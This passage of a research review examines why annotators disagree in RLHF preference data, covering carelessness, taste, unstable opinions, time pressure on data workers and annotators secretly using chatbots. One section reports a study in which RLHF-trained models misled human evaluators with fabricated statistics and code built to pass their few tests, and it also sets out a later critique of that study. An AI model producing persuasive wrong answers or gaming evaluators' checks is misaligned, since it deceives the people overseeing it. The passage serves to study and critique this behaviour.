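The main weakness of the 75% figure is that Zhang and colleagues assigned the causes afterwards, by searching the prompt and the two responses for something to explain a disagreement they already knew about. They could almost always find something, because two responses to the same prompt almost always differ in length, and usually in format as well. If one annotator had read both necklace responses with care and another had flipped a coin, the coders would have seen the same pair and presumably attributed the disagreement to verbosity. The coders' agreement with each other shows that they noticed the same differences between responses, not that those differences drove the annotators' choices.

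Zhang and colleagues drew up and checked their list only on diverging pairs. As a control, the coders could apply the same list to pairs on which annotators had agreed, without knowing which pairs were which. If they found a notable difference in length in 40% of those pairs too, the 38% and 44% in the table would be very weak evidence of why people disagree.

The list also has no entry for an annotator who didn't read the responses. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, such as a false claim about number theory, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The study never measured annotators' carelessness, and a careless choice could fall under any of the ten causes. It therefore doesn't show that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error, although Xu and colleagues cite it for that claim.

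Nor would it take much carelessness to divide a group of four. Suppose everybody would choose the same response after reading carefully, but each annotator guesses on 23% of comparisons. Any one annotator then picks the worse response 11.5% of the time, and at least one of the four disagrees with the others on about 39% of pairs, the same share as in MultiPref. (This calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences.)

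Asking annotators for their reasons when they choose would be more informative. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) did this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* and used a language model to sort 6,618 of the explanations. About 61% mentioned correctness or completeness, 24% verbosity, and 6% stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humor. Correctness is more prominent here than in the table above, where mistakes account for 24% of diverging HelpSteer2 pairs and verbosity for 44%. However, the explanations came only from annotators who agreed with the overall preference, and the guidelines had told them to weigh correctness heavily. People can also make up a respectable reason after a hasty choice. A fairer test would compare the explanations from annotators on each side of a divided pair.

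### When carelessness and taste produce the same numbers

Better coding would still leave a problem in the labels themselves, because two different groups of annotators can produce the same split. In one group, everyone reads carefully, and 68% prefer response 1. In the other, 80% of careful readers would prefer response 1, but the commitment level is only 0.6 and annotators flip a coin on the rest, so by the coin-flip formula 68% again choose response 1.

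Two annotators from the same group agree with probability 0.68² + 0.32², or about 56%, whichever group it is. If each person labels a pair only once, the labels can't be used to tell the groups apart, however many annotators are hired. With four annotators per pair, for example, all four agree on about 22% of pairs in both groups, and every other pattern of votes is also as likely in one group as in the other.

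But a developer should preserve the 68–32 split only if it comes from the careful group, because that split reflects what people think. Preserving it for the careless group will understate how many people prefer response 1 and record some random choices as a minority opinion.

Other explanations fit the same numbers. Suppose 36% of annotators prefer response 1 and the other 64% like both equally. If the task doesn't allow ties and the 64% split evenly, 68% will again choose response 1. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when the data can distinguish lasting differences between people from ties hidden by a forced choice. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues disallowed ties to make annotators look harder for differences. MultiPref allowed them, and 26% of the labels were ties in the version that *ResponseRank* (2025) used, which excluded pairs with very long texts. Two-way comparisons alone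 may not be enough to tell apart groups of people who want different things, according to Chidambaram and colleagues, whose work is summarized in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). They argue for richer feedback, such as rankings of three responses. Annotators may also lack stable preferences, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026).

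Looking across many pairs helps if careless annotators choose at random. At a commitment level of 0.6, even the most obvious winner gets only 80% of the votes, so a dataset with many nearly unanimous pairs can't contain that much guessing. But this doesn't work if careless annotators catch glaring mistakes and miss subtle ones, as in the flattened-curve version of the Bradley-Terry model. In that version, the chance that an annotator picks response 1 depends only on the product of the commitment level and the score difference. The chance is 77% with a commitment level of 0.6 and a difference of 2, and also with full commitment and a difference of 1.2. Even with comparisons of every pair in the dataset, a developer would need other evidence to tell these two cases apart, such as whether annotators give the same answer when they see a pair again.

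### Letting annotators correct themselves

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to separate error from legitimate variation, though it used a different task. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed. They decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and briefly explained every label. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each one made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own explanation.

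One item paired the statement that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents" with the claim that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator marked the claim as following from the statement, and another marked it as contradicting the statement. Both later rejected their own explanations. The remaining label was "neither", because the statement doesn't include a maximum price.

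Annotators stood by 89% of their explanations, but 188 of the 500 items (38%) had at least one label that counted as an error. Removing the explanations that annotators had rejected raised chance-corrected agreement from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from about 1.8 to 1.5. Correcting the annotators' many mistakes therefore left most of the disagreement in place, which is probably the best evidence that careful people can keep disagreeing after they have had a chance to reconsider.

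It is unclear how far this carries over to preference data. The annotators, who were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers, each spent about 26 hours on the first round, or roughly three minutes per item. Hurried crowdworkers might make many more mistakes. Some annotators may also have changed their minds after seeing other people's explanations, so a rejected label wasn't necessarily careless.

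In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these data with a model that separates four sources of disagreement: how hard the item is, each annotator's general tendencies, momentary lapses, and lasting differences in how people interpret an item. They found signs of all four. Annotators were far more likely to depart from the consensus on ambiguous items, partly because the researchers used the labels to decide which items were ambiguous. But annotators were somewhat less likely to reject their own explanations on those items. If they had been guessing, they would be expected to reject more of them. Some annotators also accepted each other's reasoning more often than would be expected from their general strictness.

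Chew and colleagues don't treat this as proof that there are several valid answers. Two annotators may keep agreeing because they share a shortcut, such as looking for words that appear in both sentences, or expertise that the others lack. Four annotators are also very few for estimating how people differ. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical method for larger groups that estimates each annotator's competence while allowing whole subpopulations to differ. This should work well against scattered guessing, but it would have more trouble with a subpopulation whose members all favor longer responses without reading them, since their labels would look like a shared preference.

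The results on predicting disagreement give the label-variation view some further support. Zhang and colleagues' models predicted from the text, somewhat better than chance, which pairs would divide people, which would be impossible if all disagreement were random and unrelated to the text. But disagreement would also be predictable if annotators took more shortcuts on long or difficult pairs. To distinguish these explanations, Chew and colleagues recommend asking annotators to judge some items more than once, having the same people label overlapping sets of items, and recording how long they take. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets mostly contain just one label for each comparison, either from one person or combined from several people's labels.

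## The view that annotators often have no settled or competent judgment

Annotators can be willing and attentive and still give unreliable labels. One may read two responses carefully and have no opinion about which is better, or have one that would be different next week. Another may hold a firm opinion that is wrong because they don't know the subject or don't have time to check. Both explanations so far depend on careful annotators reaching a judgment worth recording.

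### Answers from people without opinions

Survey researchers encountered the first problem long before RLHF. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers that the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people seemed to be choosing more or less at random. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and annotators may also give them because they usually can't submit a task without choosing.

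The psychologist Paul Slovic described a milder problem in a 1995 article, *The Construction of Preference*. People often have no ready-made preference, so they build one when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, they may choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. An annotator might likewise sincerely judge the same cautious answer to be balanced on Monday and evasive on Thursday.

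A constructed preference still contains some information. If an annotator would pick response A in 75% of settings, the Bradley-Terry model can treat that as a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to RLHF, accept that training on such labels can be reasonable. They object to giving the same treatment to labels that have no preference behind them or that depend on something a model shouldn't learn from, such as the order of the responses.

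### Near-repeats in two public datasets

Preference datasets rarely show the same person the same thing twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets of scores instead. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), 1,500 crowdworkers held 8,011 conversations with language models and scored the responses. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), which reuses the data, the crowdworkers scored up to four models' responses to their first message and two responses to each later one. They moved a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect" without seeing the underlying number. For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people on Prolific rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were deliberately borderline.

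Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar prompts were in meaning, with a maximum of 1. In PRISM, they matched prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so they lowered the threshold to 0.7 for that dataset, which produced only seven pairs of prompts. They called two ratings by the same person inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs of ratings (19.9%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

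They also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine among annotators. The 56.4% almost certainly comes from a much wider pool of pairs than the overall rate of 19.9%. An appendix mentions that, in earlier drafts, only 26.55% of PRISM annotators had any inconsistent pair, which would make the median zero. But it also describes the wider pool, which has 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent.

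The wider pool probably provides little evidence about inconsistency. PRISM's participants wrote 27,172 messages, about 18 each, and are unlikely to have repeated themselves often enough to produce so many pairs. Most of these pairs are more likely to be different responses to a single message, because participants had to score each response separately. Giving one response 80 and another 40 isn't inconsistent. Even among the 136 inconsistent pairs in the narrower pool, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses.

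The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. In four of the seven pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps on its students. An annotator who rates the second 20 points higher has noticed the difference. Based on the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs are of this kind.

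### The same response with two different scores

A stricter search of PRISM left 44 pairs in which one person gave different scores to identical responses from the same model to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues read all 44 pairs and sorted them into four groups.

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
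| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A response agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers relied heavily on the topic of each exchange to sort the inconsistent scores. If they couldn't think of a reason to like a response more on one day than another, they tended to classify the scores as a non-attitude. They put all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and the like in that group, mostly because of this rule.

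A careless movement of the slider would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues blame carelessness when a response is obviously bad. They suggest that the person who gave 47 to an echo of the user's message hadn't read it. They classify a score of 10 for a good greeting as a non-attitude, though the person who gave it may not have read the response either. They acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking and that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

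The different scores could also have more ordinary explanations. Participants scored responses next to each other, so a plain greeting's score might depend on whether the response beside it was warmer or garbled. Some of the 44 pairs may also have appeared on the screen together. People rarely type the same sentence about insurrections on two occasions, but PRISM's later turns showed two responses from the same model, and a model can produce the same text twice. Different scores for two copies shown together would be odd, but they wouldn't show that an opinion had changed between occasions.

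The 57% is a share of the inconsistent pairs only. Ghafouri and colleagues started from ratings at least 15 points apart, so the 44 cases can't show how often people change their score when they see the same response again.

### Two wordings of the same request

PluriHarms allows a better test, because three of its seven pairs make what Ghafouri and colleagues consider the same request in different words. On those three pairs, an annotator's two ratings were within 15 points 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about suppressing automatic shutdown. On the four pairs with a real difference, annotators rated the milder prompt as clearly more harmful 7.9% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for a scene of children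 tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and annotators may have disagreed. The two reactor prompts received average ratings of 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators as a group treated them as somewhat different. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a survey with reworded prompts, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

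Ghafouri and colleagues argue against carelessness as an explanation for annotators' inconsistency, on the grounds that the inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and rate clear-cut items consistently. They give no figures for this. Even if true, it is a weak argument, because people can pass such checks and still miss a lot, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo's crowd workers did.

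Their other reply is that inconsistency varies with wording and content. The appendix includes figures for three pairs of equivalent prompts. Only 5.0% of annotators gave ratings more than 30 points apart to a pair of harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, compared with 24.2% for the reactor pair and 22.2% for a pair about finding weaknesses in software. If annotators had moved the slider at random on some fixed share of prompts, the Goldman Sachs pair should have been at least as inconsistent as the others, since a random score is usually far from the low score a harmless question gets. So random clicking can't explain most of the inconsistency on the technical pairs.

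An annotator who skims a technical prompt may react to whichever alarming word they notice. Ghafouri and colleagues point to another possibility, that ordinary annotators don't know enough about reactors or software security to judge how dangerous a request is. Such annotators have to rely on the wording, however carefully they read.

### Whether inconsistent annotators change the verdict

Inconsistent annotators would do more damage if they also leaned in one direction. Ghafouri and colleagues split the PluriHarms annotators in half by consistency and found that the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

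However, they didn't measure consistency here by comparing repeated or matched ratings. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and for each annotator and theme calculated

(variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme) / (expected variance of the same number of that annotator's ratings drawn at random)

Ghafouri and colleagues treat a high ratio as inconsistency and associate a ratio of about 1 with weak or absent preferences. But an annotator who rates mild prompts 10, moderate ones 50 and severe ones 90 in every theme would have a ratio of about 1. Another who rates every privacy prompt 30 and every self-harm prompt 90 would have a ratio of 0. Each might repeat their ratings exactly a month later. The ratio measures how far a person judges by topic, and the 13-point gap may mean only that people who judge by topic are stricter.

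The published figure of 18.6% presumably adds together two comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small panels by drawing five annotators at a time and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Filtering out the less consistent annotators accounts for only the 17, or 11.3%. Many of the prompts were borderline, so a modest shift in strictness would move some of them across the cutoff. As Ghafouri and colleagues say, it is not yet known whether this kind of filtering would improve a reward model.

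### Asking people to choose again

Deliberately repeating a comparison is more informative than finding near-repeats afterwards. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants, paid $14 an hour, compared two responses to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT themselves, so they presumably knew what they had wanted. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had first called it much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

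Someone who picks a favored response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would repeat their own choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Different annotators in OpenAI's early projects agreed with each other slightly more often, at 72% to 77%. The tasks aren't comparable enough to conclude much from the difference, but people who change their own answers this often will also disagree with each other often, even if their tastes are identical. But the test was very small, and only 29 of the 75 were slight preferences, so the true rate for those could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Switching to "about the same" also counted as changing sides, and some changes may have been lapses of attention.

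People can be more consistent on other questions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, and later saw some of the pairs again in the opposite order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. One point is a fairly large difference on a five-point scale, and similarity may be easier to judge than quality. Still, the result suggests that consistency depends on the kind of question as well as the annotator's diligence.

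In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether annotators notice when someone changes their answer. Fifty people on Prolific each made 20 comparisons from Anthropic's data and explained half of their choices in writing. For four of those explanations, the page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. Annotators did not object to 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected at all. One annotator had chosen a response that mentioned the planet Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other response, which calls Lucifer itself a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

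The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because Wu never asked people to make the same choice again. Some of the written reasons referred to the response that the annotator had actually chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, in several cases only when asked in a questionnaire afterwards. Some probably noticed and kept quiet because they had nothing to gain by objecting. Others may have skimmed both responses and forgotten which was which. The experiment does show that many people will explain a choice they never made, which casts doubt on written explanations as evidence of why annotators chose as they did.

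### Wrong answers that sound right

Annotators may also lack the ability to judge a response, and their misjudgments can be quite consistent. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared evaluators' verdicts on outputs from before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators from Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct, with the help of an argument written by a model. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The false-positive rate is how often evaluators accepted a wrong output.

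| Task and reward used in training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | False-positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model for this task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks themselves. On the passage questions, they learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and invented evidence, such as statistics. On the programming task, they wrote tangled programs that passed the three to five tests an evaluator typically tried but failed others.

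The evaluators don't seem to have put in less effort after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the passage questions before and after it, and they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests on the programs produced after it. Wen and colleagues also paid them more for correct verdicts. On the passage questions, they paid $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

Later work has undermined the claim about RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that, during training on the passage questions, the model received only the first few hundred words of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, this wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. Wen and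 colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators also can't check everything.

When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering, RLHF with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain on the programming task, where cut-off prompts affected roughly a third of the problems. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but Wen and colleagues' results no longer show that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading.

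The evidence about the evaluators is stronger. Regardless of what produced the arguments, evaluators with a financial incentive to be right accepted most of the persuasive wrong ones. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, they accepted between 41% and 47% of its wrong answers about the passages.

It is less clear that Wen and colleagues' evaluators lacked ability. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, and to read that in three minutes they would have had to read about five times as fast as most adults do. The answer key came from people who had no time limit. The evaluators might have matched it given half an hour, so "couldn't tell" here means they couldn't tell in the time allowed.

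In commercial annotation, the client or vendor sets the time limit and assigns the tasks, so what looks like incompetence can result from the terms of work. A lawyer who could find the flaw in a contract in 20 minutes will miss it if the limit is five. Annotators who earn nothing for skipping a task also have a reason to guess on subjects they don't know. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend realistic time limits, pay that doesn't penalize slow work, and an "unsure" option that annotators can use freely.

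Difficulty also weakens the incentive to try. At Wen and colleagues' rates, someone flipping a coin on the passage questions would earn an average of $2.25 per question. In the first row of the table, evaluators who used their full three minutes were right about 57% of the time before RLHF and earned about $2.36. After RLHF they were right about 42% of the time and earned about $2.12, so they would have made more by guessing. An accuracy bonus gives annotators little reason to read closely if the time limit keeps close reading from improving their accuracy.

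## How common careless annotation is

Better terms of work could remove much of the disagreement in preference data if annotators guess on a quarter of their comparisons, but not if they guess on one in fifty, because most of the disagreement must then come from differing tastes and hard questions. The leading AI companies don't appear to publish how often their annotators guess, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

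### What annotators report about time limits

Vendors commonly measure data work by average handling time, or how long a task takes, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *How is Data Work for AI Counted (and accounted for)*. In an AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 US data workers, 69% had to meet a similar target, the "average estimated time" for a task. More than half of those workers, or over a third of everyone surveyed, said it was often too short to do the task accurately. A rater at Telus, a vendor that works for Google, described having five minutes to check a YouTube video that could run for three hours, and anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five.

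The union and the advocacy group behind the survey tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then distributed the survey through social media and workers' networks between April and July 2025. Workers with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The respondents also included content writers and internet safety evaluators, some of whom may never compare two model responses.

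More than 60% said they skip tasks or pass them on at least occasionally because the time is too short, and 33% do so frequently every week. An annotator who skips a task doesn't leave a bad label behind, so skipping isn't careless. But clients can discourage it. Google used to encourage its raters to pass on specialized content they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood.

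Only 14% of respondents said the metrics for staying in good standing were completely clear, and 36% called them very unclear. Workers who can see the timer but don't know how the vendor judges accuracy can be sure of meeting only the time target. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis predicts that these workers will shift effort toward speed.

Targets based on averages could also tighten over time. Suppose three annotators take four, six and eight minutes per task, and the vendor sets the target at the average, six. If the slowest annotator speeds up to meet it, the average falls to 5 minutes 20 seconds, and two annotators are now too slow. Repeatedly resetting the target to the new average would push everyone toward four minutes, whether the fastest annotator is skilled or careless. Vendors may not recalculate their targets this way, but one worker on Google projects described not knowing whether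 their own pace was average or the fastest, with everyone under the same pressure.

Press reports describe similar limits. Raters at GlobalLogic, another vendor that works for Google, had task timers of about five minutes, according to Particle News, which summarizes reporting by WIRED. A GlobalLogic contractor interviewed for the union's survey also mentioned a five-minute limit. These accounts support each other, though organizers and reporters may have spoken to some of the same people. Google replied that GlobalLogic or its subcontractors employed the workers and were responsible for their working conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation (2025), which quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors.

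Clients sometimes ask for quick judgments. In 2023, Google told workers in its guidelines for rating its chatbot Bard to rely in some cases on what they knew or a quick web search, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. They did "not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One example in Google's training documents concerned doses of a blood pressure drug, so a rater who approved a wrong dose after a quick look might have been following instructions.

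AlgorithmWatch contacted over 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed more than 50 for its investigation of Outlier and its competitors. Outlier workers who ran out of time could abandon the task or continue at a lower pay rate. On some projects, they earned nothing if they hadn't finished when the extra time ran out. One worker in India had been comparing two models' answers to the same prompt, which is the task that produces preference data. The worker expected $20 to $30, but Outlier suspended the account for an alleged breach of policy and paid nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but didn't answer its specific questions.

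The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers on such platforms, and nearly all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay, according to Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026). One designer earned $21 an hour labeling videos for Meta until the project ended. Days later the same work reappeared under another name at $16 an hour. VnExpress' *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* may cover the same project. It describes a Mercor contractor who earned $5 an hour less after moving to a nearly identical project. Mercor's head of communications called the contractors' claims "inaccurate".

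Some of these complaints have reached court. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, sued Scale AI in December 2024, alleging unpaid overtime and too little time to complete tasks, among other things. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, but deny breaking the law. Infobae reports that the judge had given only preliminary approval by 17 November 2026. If the settlement goes through, no court will decide whether the time limits were too short.

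All this is good evidence that many annotators have a reason to hurry, but much weaker evidence that they do careless work, and some of it suggests the opposite. A worker who complains of being paid for five minutes after working for ten still spent ten minutes on the task. A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch that they spent two hours reworking a document, then faced getting no pay because the timer ran out before they had fixed the last error. Annotators who respond to pressure by clicking at random have less to complain about and less reason to talk to a reporter.

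Job insecurity could make annotators more careful or less. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired for and fired from seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. (Mercor says it gives workers as much notice as possible when projects change.) Someone who expects to lose the job in two weeks has little to gain from a good record. But Bianet reports that contractors on one lab's project worried openly that a single poorly rated task could get them removed, which would be a reason to take care over any work the client might check.

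### Spam and sold accounts

Leaked documents from Scale AI are more direct evidence of bad work, and the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem in its own files. Its "Bulba Experts" program was supposed to provide Google with experts to train its AI systems. Futurism, citing Inc., reports that between March 2023 and April 2024 contributors flooded the program with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and GPT-generated text.

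However, the documents describe spam that people submitted, and a vendor can remove spam before delivering the data. The examples also come from writing tasks, where careless work can show up as gibberish. A random click on a comparison looks like an ordinary vote for one response, so spam could be just as common in comparisons and much harder to notice.

Some people also do the work under another person's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* traces a black market in accounts for AI training platforms, including Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. Researchers recruited participants through Prolific for several experiments on annotators, including the mouse-tracking study by de Langis and colleagues. The existence of a market doesn't show what share of accounts have been traded.

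People who buy an account aren't necessarily careless, but they may lack the qualifications that got it approved, and the original owner's screening results don't measure the buyer's ability. If two people share an account, they will look like one annotator who keeps changing their mind, and a developer might mistake their difference in taste for carelessness or an unsettled preference.

### Why a discard rate isn't a carelessness rate

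Researchers who hire crowdworkers often report how many they had to exclude, and the share can be high. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) disregarded 23 of 41 crowdworkers (56%) for inattentiveness and poor annotations. Each crowdworker received £15 for about an hour's work, reading 48 Reddit comments and deciding whether "they" referred to a group, nobody in particular, or one specific person. The task had an answer key and did not involve judging preferences.

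The 56% comes mostly from the way Hartmann selected annotators. Four of each person's 48 comments served as attention checks because they made sense only to someone who opened the original Reddit thread. Hartmann excluded anyone who scored below chance on these checks, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. The second step would have excluded half the pool even if everyone had been perfectly attentive. Of the 48 people in the pool (41 crowdworkers and seven local students), 20 remained.

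If 20 people were half of those who passed, then about 40 passed and about eight failed, a failure rate of about 17%. But four questions are too few to measure attention well. With three possible answers to each question, scoring below chance means getting at most one of the four right, and someone guessing at random has a 41% chance of passing. If all eight who failed were guessing on every question, the pool probably included 13 or 14 guessers, or about 28%. However, a careful annotator who gets 70% of these questions right would still fail the check about 8% of the time, which could account for four of the eight failures.

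Overall accuracy gives another rough estimate. The 41 crowdworkers, who had all listed skills in English language on Prolific, labeled 68.5% of the comments correctly, compared with 80.8% for the students. If careful crowdworkers would have been as accurate as the students, guessing on 26% of the comments would explain the gap. However, the gap wasn't statistically significant, and Hartmann had recruited students who did well in linguistics classes, two of whom had taken a course on gender and sexuality in English. Some errors also came from the instructions. Annotators were supposed to treat "everyone" as plural, but many marked it as generic, which seemed to fit the definition they were given. Hartmann decided to revise the categories.

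So the same 48 people could include very few careless annotators or more than a quarter. Discard rates for preference data are ambiguous in the same way. Wang, Dong and colleagues discarded HelpSteer2 annotations largely because annotators disagreed, which careful annotators also do.

The mouse-tracking experiment comes closest to observing careless preference comparisons directly, and workers in it hardly ever chose without reading. It doesn't show how often annotators read only half of each response and miss what matters, or how they behave on their fiftieth comparison of the day.

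### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator can also submit a label that a language model produced. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, a 2026 review of the problem by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, cites two figures on crowdworkers' use of these models. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40% of crowdworkers relied on them to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues (not the Zhang who led *Diverging Preferences*) reported that 34% of participants on Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing, so neither measures how often annotators use language models to compare responses.

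Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. A researcher who saw one such answer counts the same as one who saw hundreds, so the figure doesn't measure how many workers used a language model.

Among researchers with more than five years' experience, the figure was 60%. Velutharambath and colleagues take the increase with experience as evidence that some chatbot use goes unnoticed. But experienced researchers have also run more studies. If each study had a 10% chance of containing at least one visible case, 41% of researchers would have seen one after five studies and 61% after nine, even if they were all equally observant.

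Detection relied mostly on judgment. Of the 44, 28 mentioned a writing style that resembled AI, and only five used automated detectors. Six left suspected answers in their data without any special treatment. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

It is unclear whether annotators would use chatbots more for comparisons or for writing. A chatbot can save several minutes on a paragraph, but an annotator who only wants to finish a comparison can click on either response faster than they can paste both into a chatbot. Chatbots become more attractive if the client checks for guessing or asks for a written explanation, so stricter checks could lead some annotators to stop guessing and start copying a chatbot's answers. Copied choices are also harder to detect than copied writing because a click has no writing style, but Mercor has caught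 some of its contractors using chatbots.

Copying answers from a chatbot may improve accuracy where there is a right answer. In Hartmann's pronoun task, the best language model labeled 94.5% of the comments correctly, and eight of the ten most accurate participants were language models. A crowdworker who secretly used one would probably have passed the attention check and been in the half that Hartmann kept. Selecting annotators by accuracy can thus increase the share of labels that come from chatbots.

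Submitting a chatbot's answers is a bigger problem for preference data, because the developer is paying to find out what people think. Suppose 60% of careful readers prefer response 2, but a popular chatbot picks response 1, and 30% of annotators submit its choice. Response 1 then gets 58% of the votes (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), and the dataset records the chatbot's choice as the majority preference. If the same 30% had guessed at random, response 2 would still have won, with 57%.

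Annotators who use the same chatbot also tend to agree with each other, so their labels look reliable. Their labels may hide real disagreement, since a chatbot may pick a clear winner where people are divided, as Zhang and colleagues' AI judge often did. A developer who checks an AI judge against such labels will overestimate how well it predicts people's choices, because some of the labels come from language models. Developers can also buy AI-generated comparisons openly, usually for much less than they pay annotators.

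### Figures that would give the rate

Workers' complaints show that annotators have a motive to cut corners, and the leaked documents and exclusions show that some do. None of this evidence shows how common careless annotation is in a leading lab's preference data. The rate would be more useful as a share of comparisons than as a share of annotators, because annotators who skim complete more comparisons. If 10% of annotators skim and work four times as fast as the rest, they produce about 31% of the comparisons.

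Vendors could estimate part of the rate of careless annotation from golden questions, the hidden items with known answers that they use to check annotators. They would need to publish the results for all annotators, including those they later removed, along with the share of each annotator's work that reached the client. An annotator who guesses on two-way comparisons with an obvious winner is right half the time, so a failure rate of 5% would suggest guessing on about 10% of comparisons. This estimate would miss annotators who skim but still notice obvious differences.

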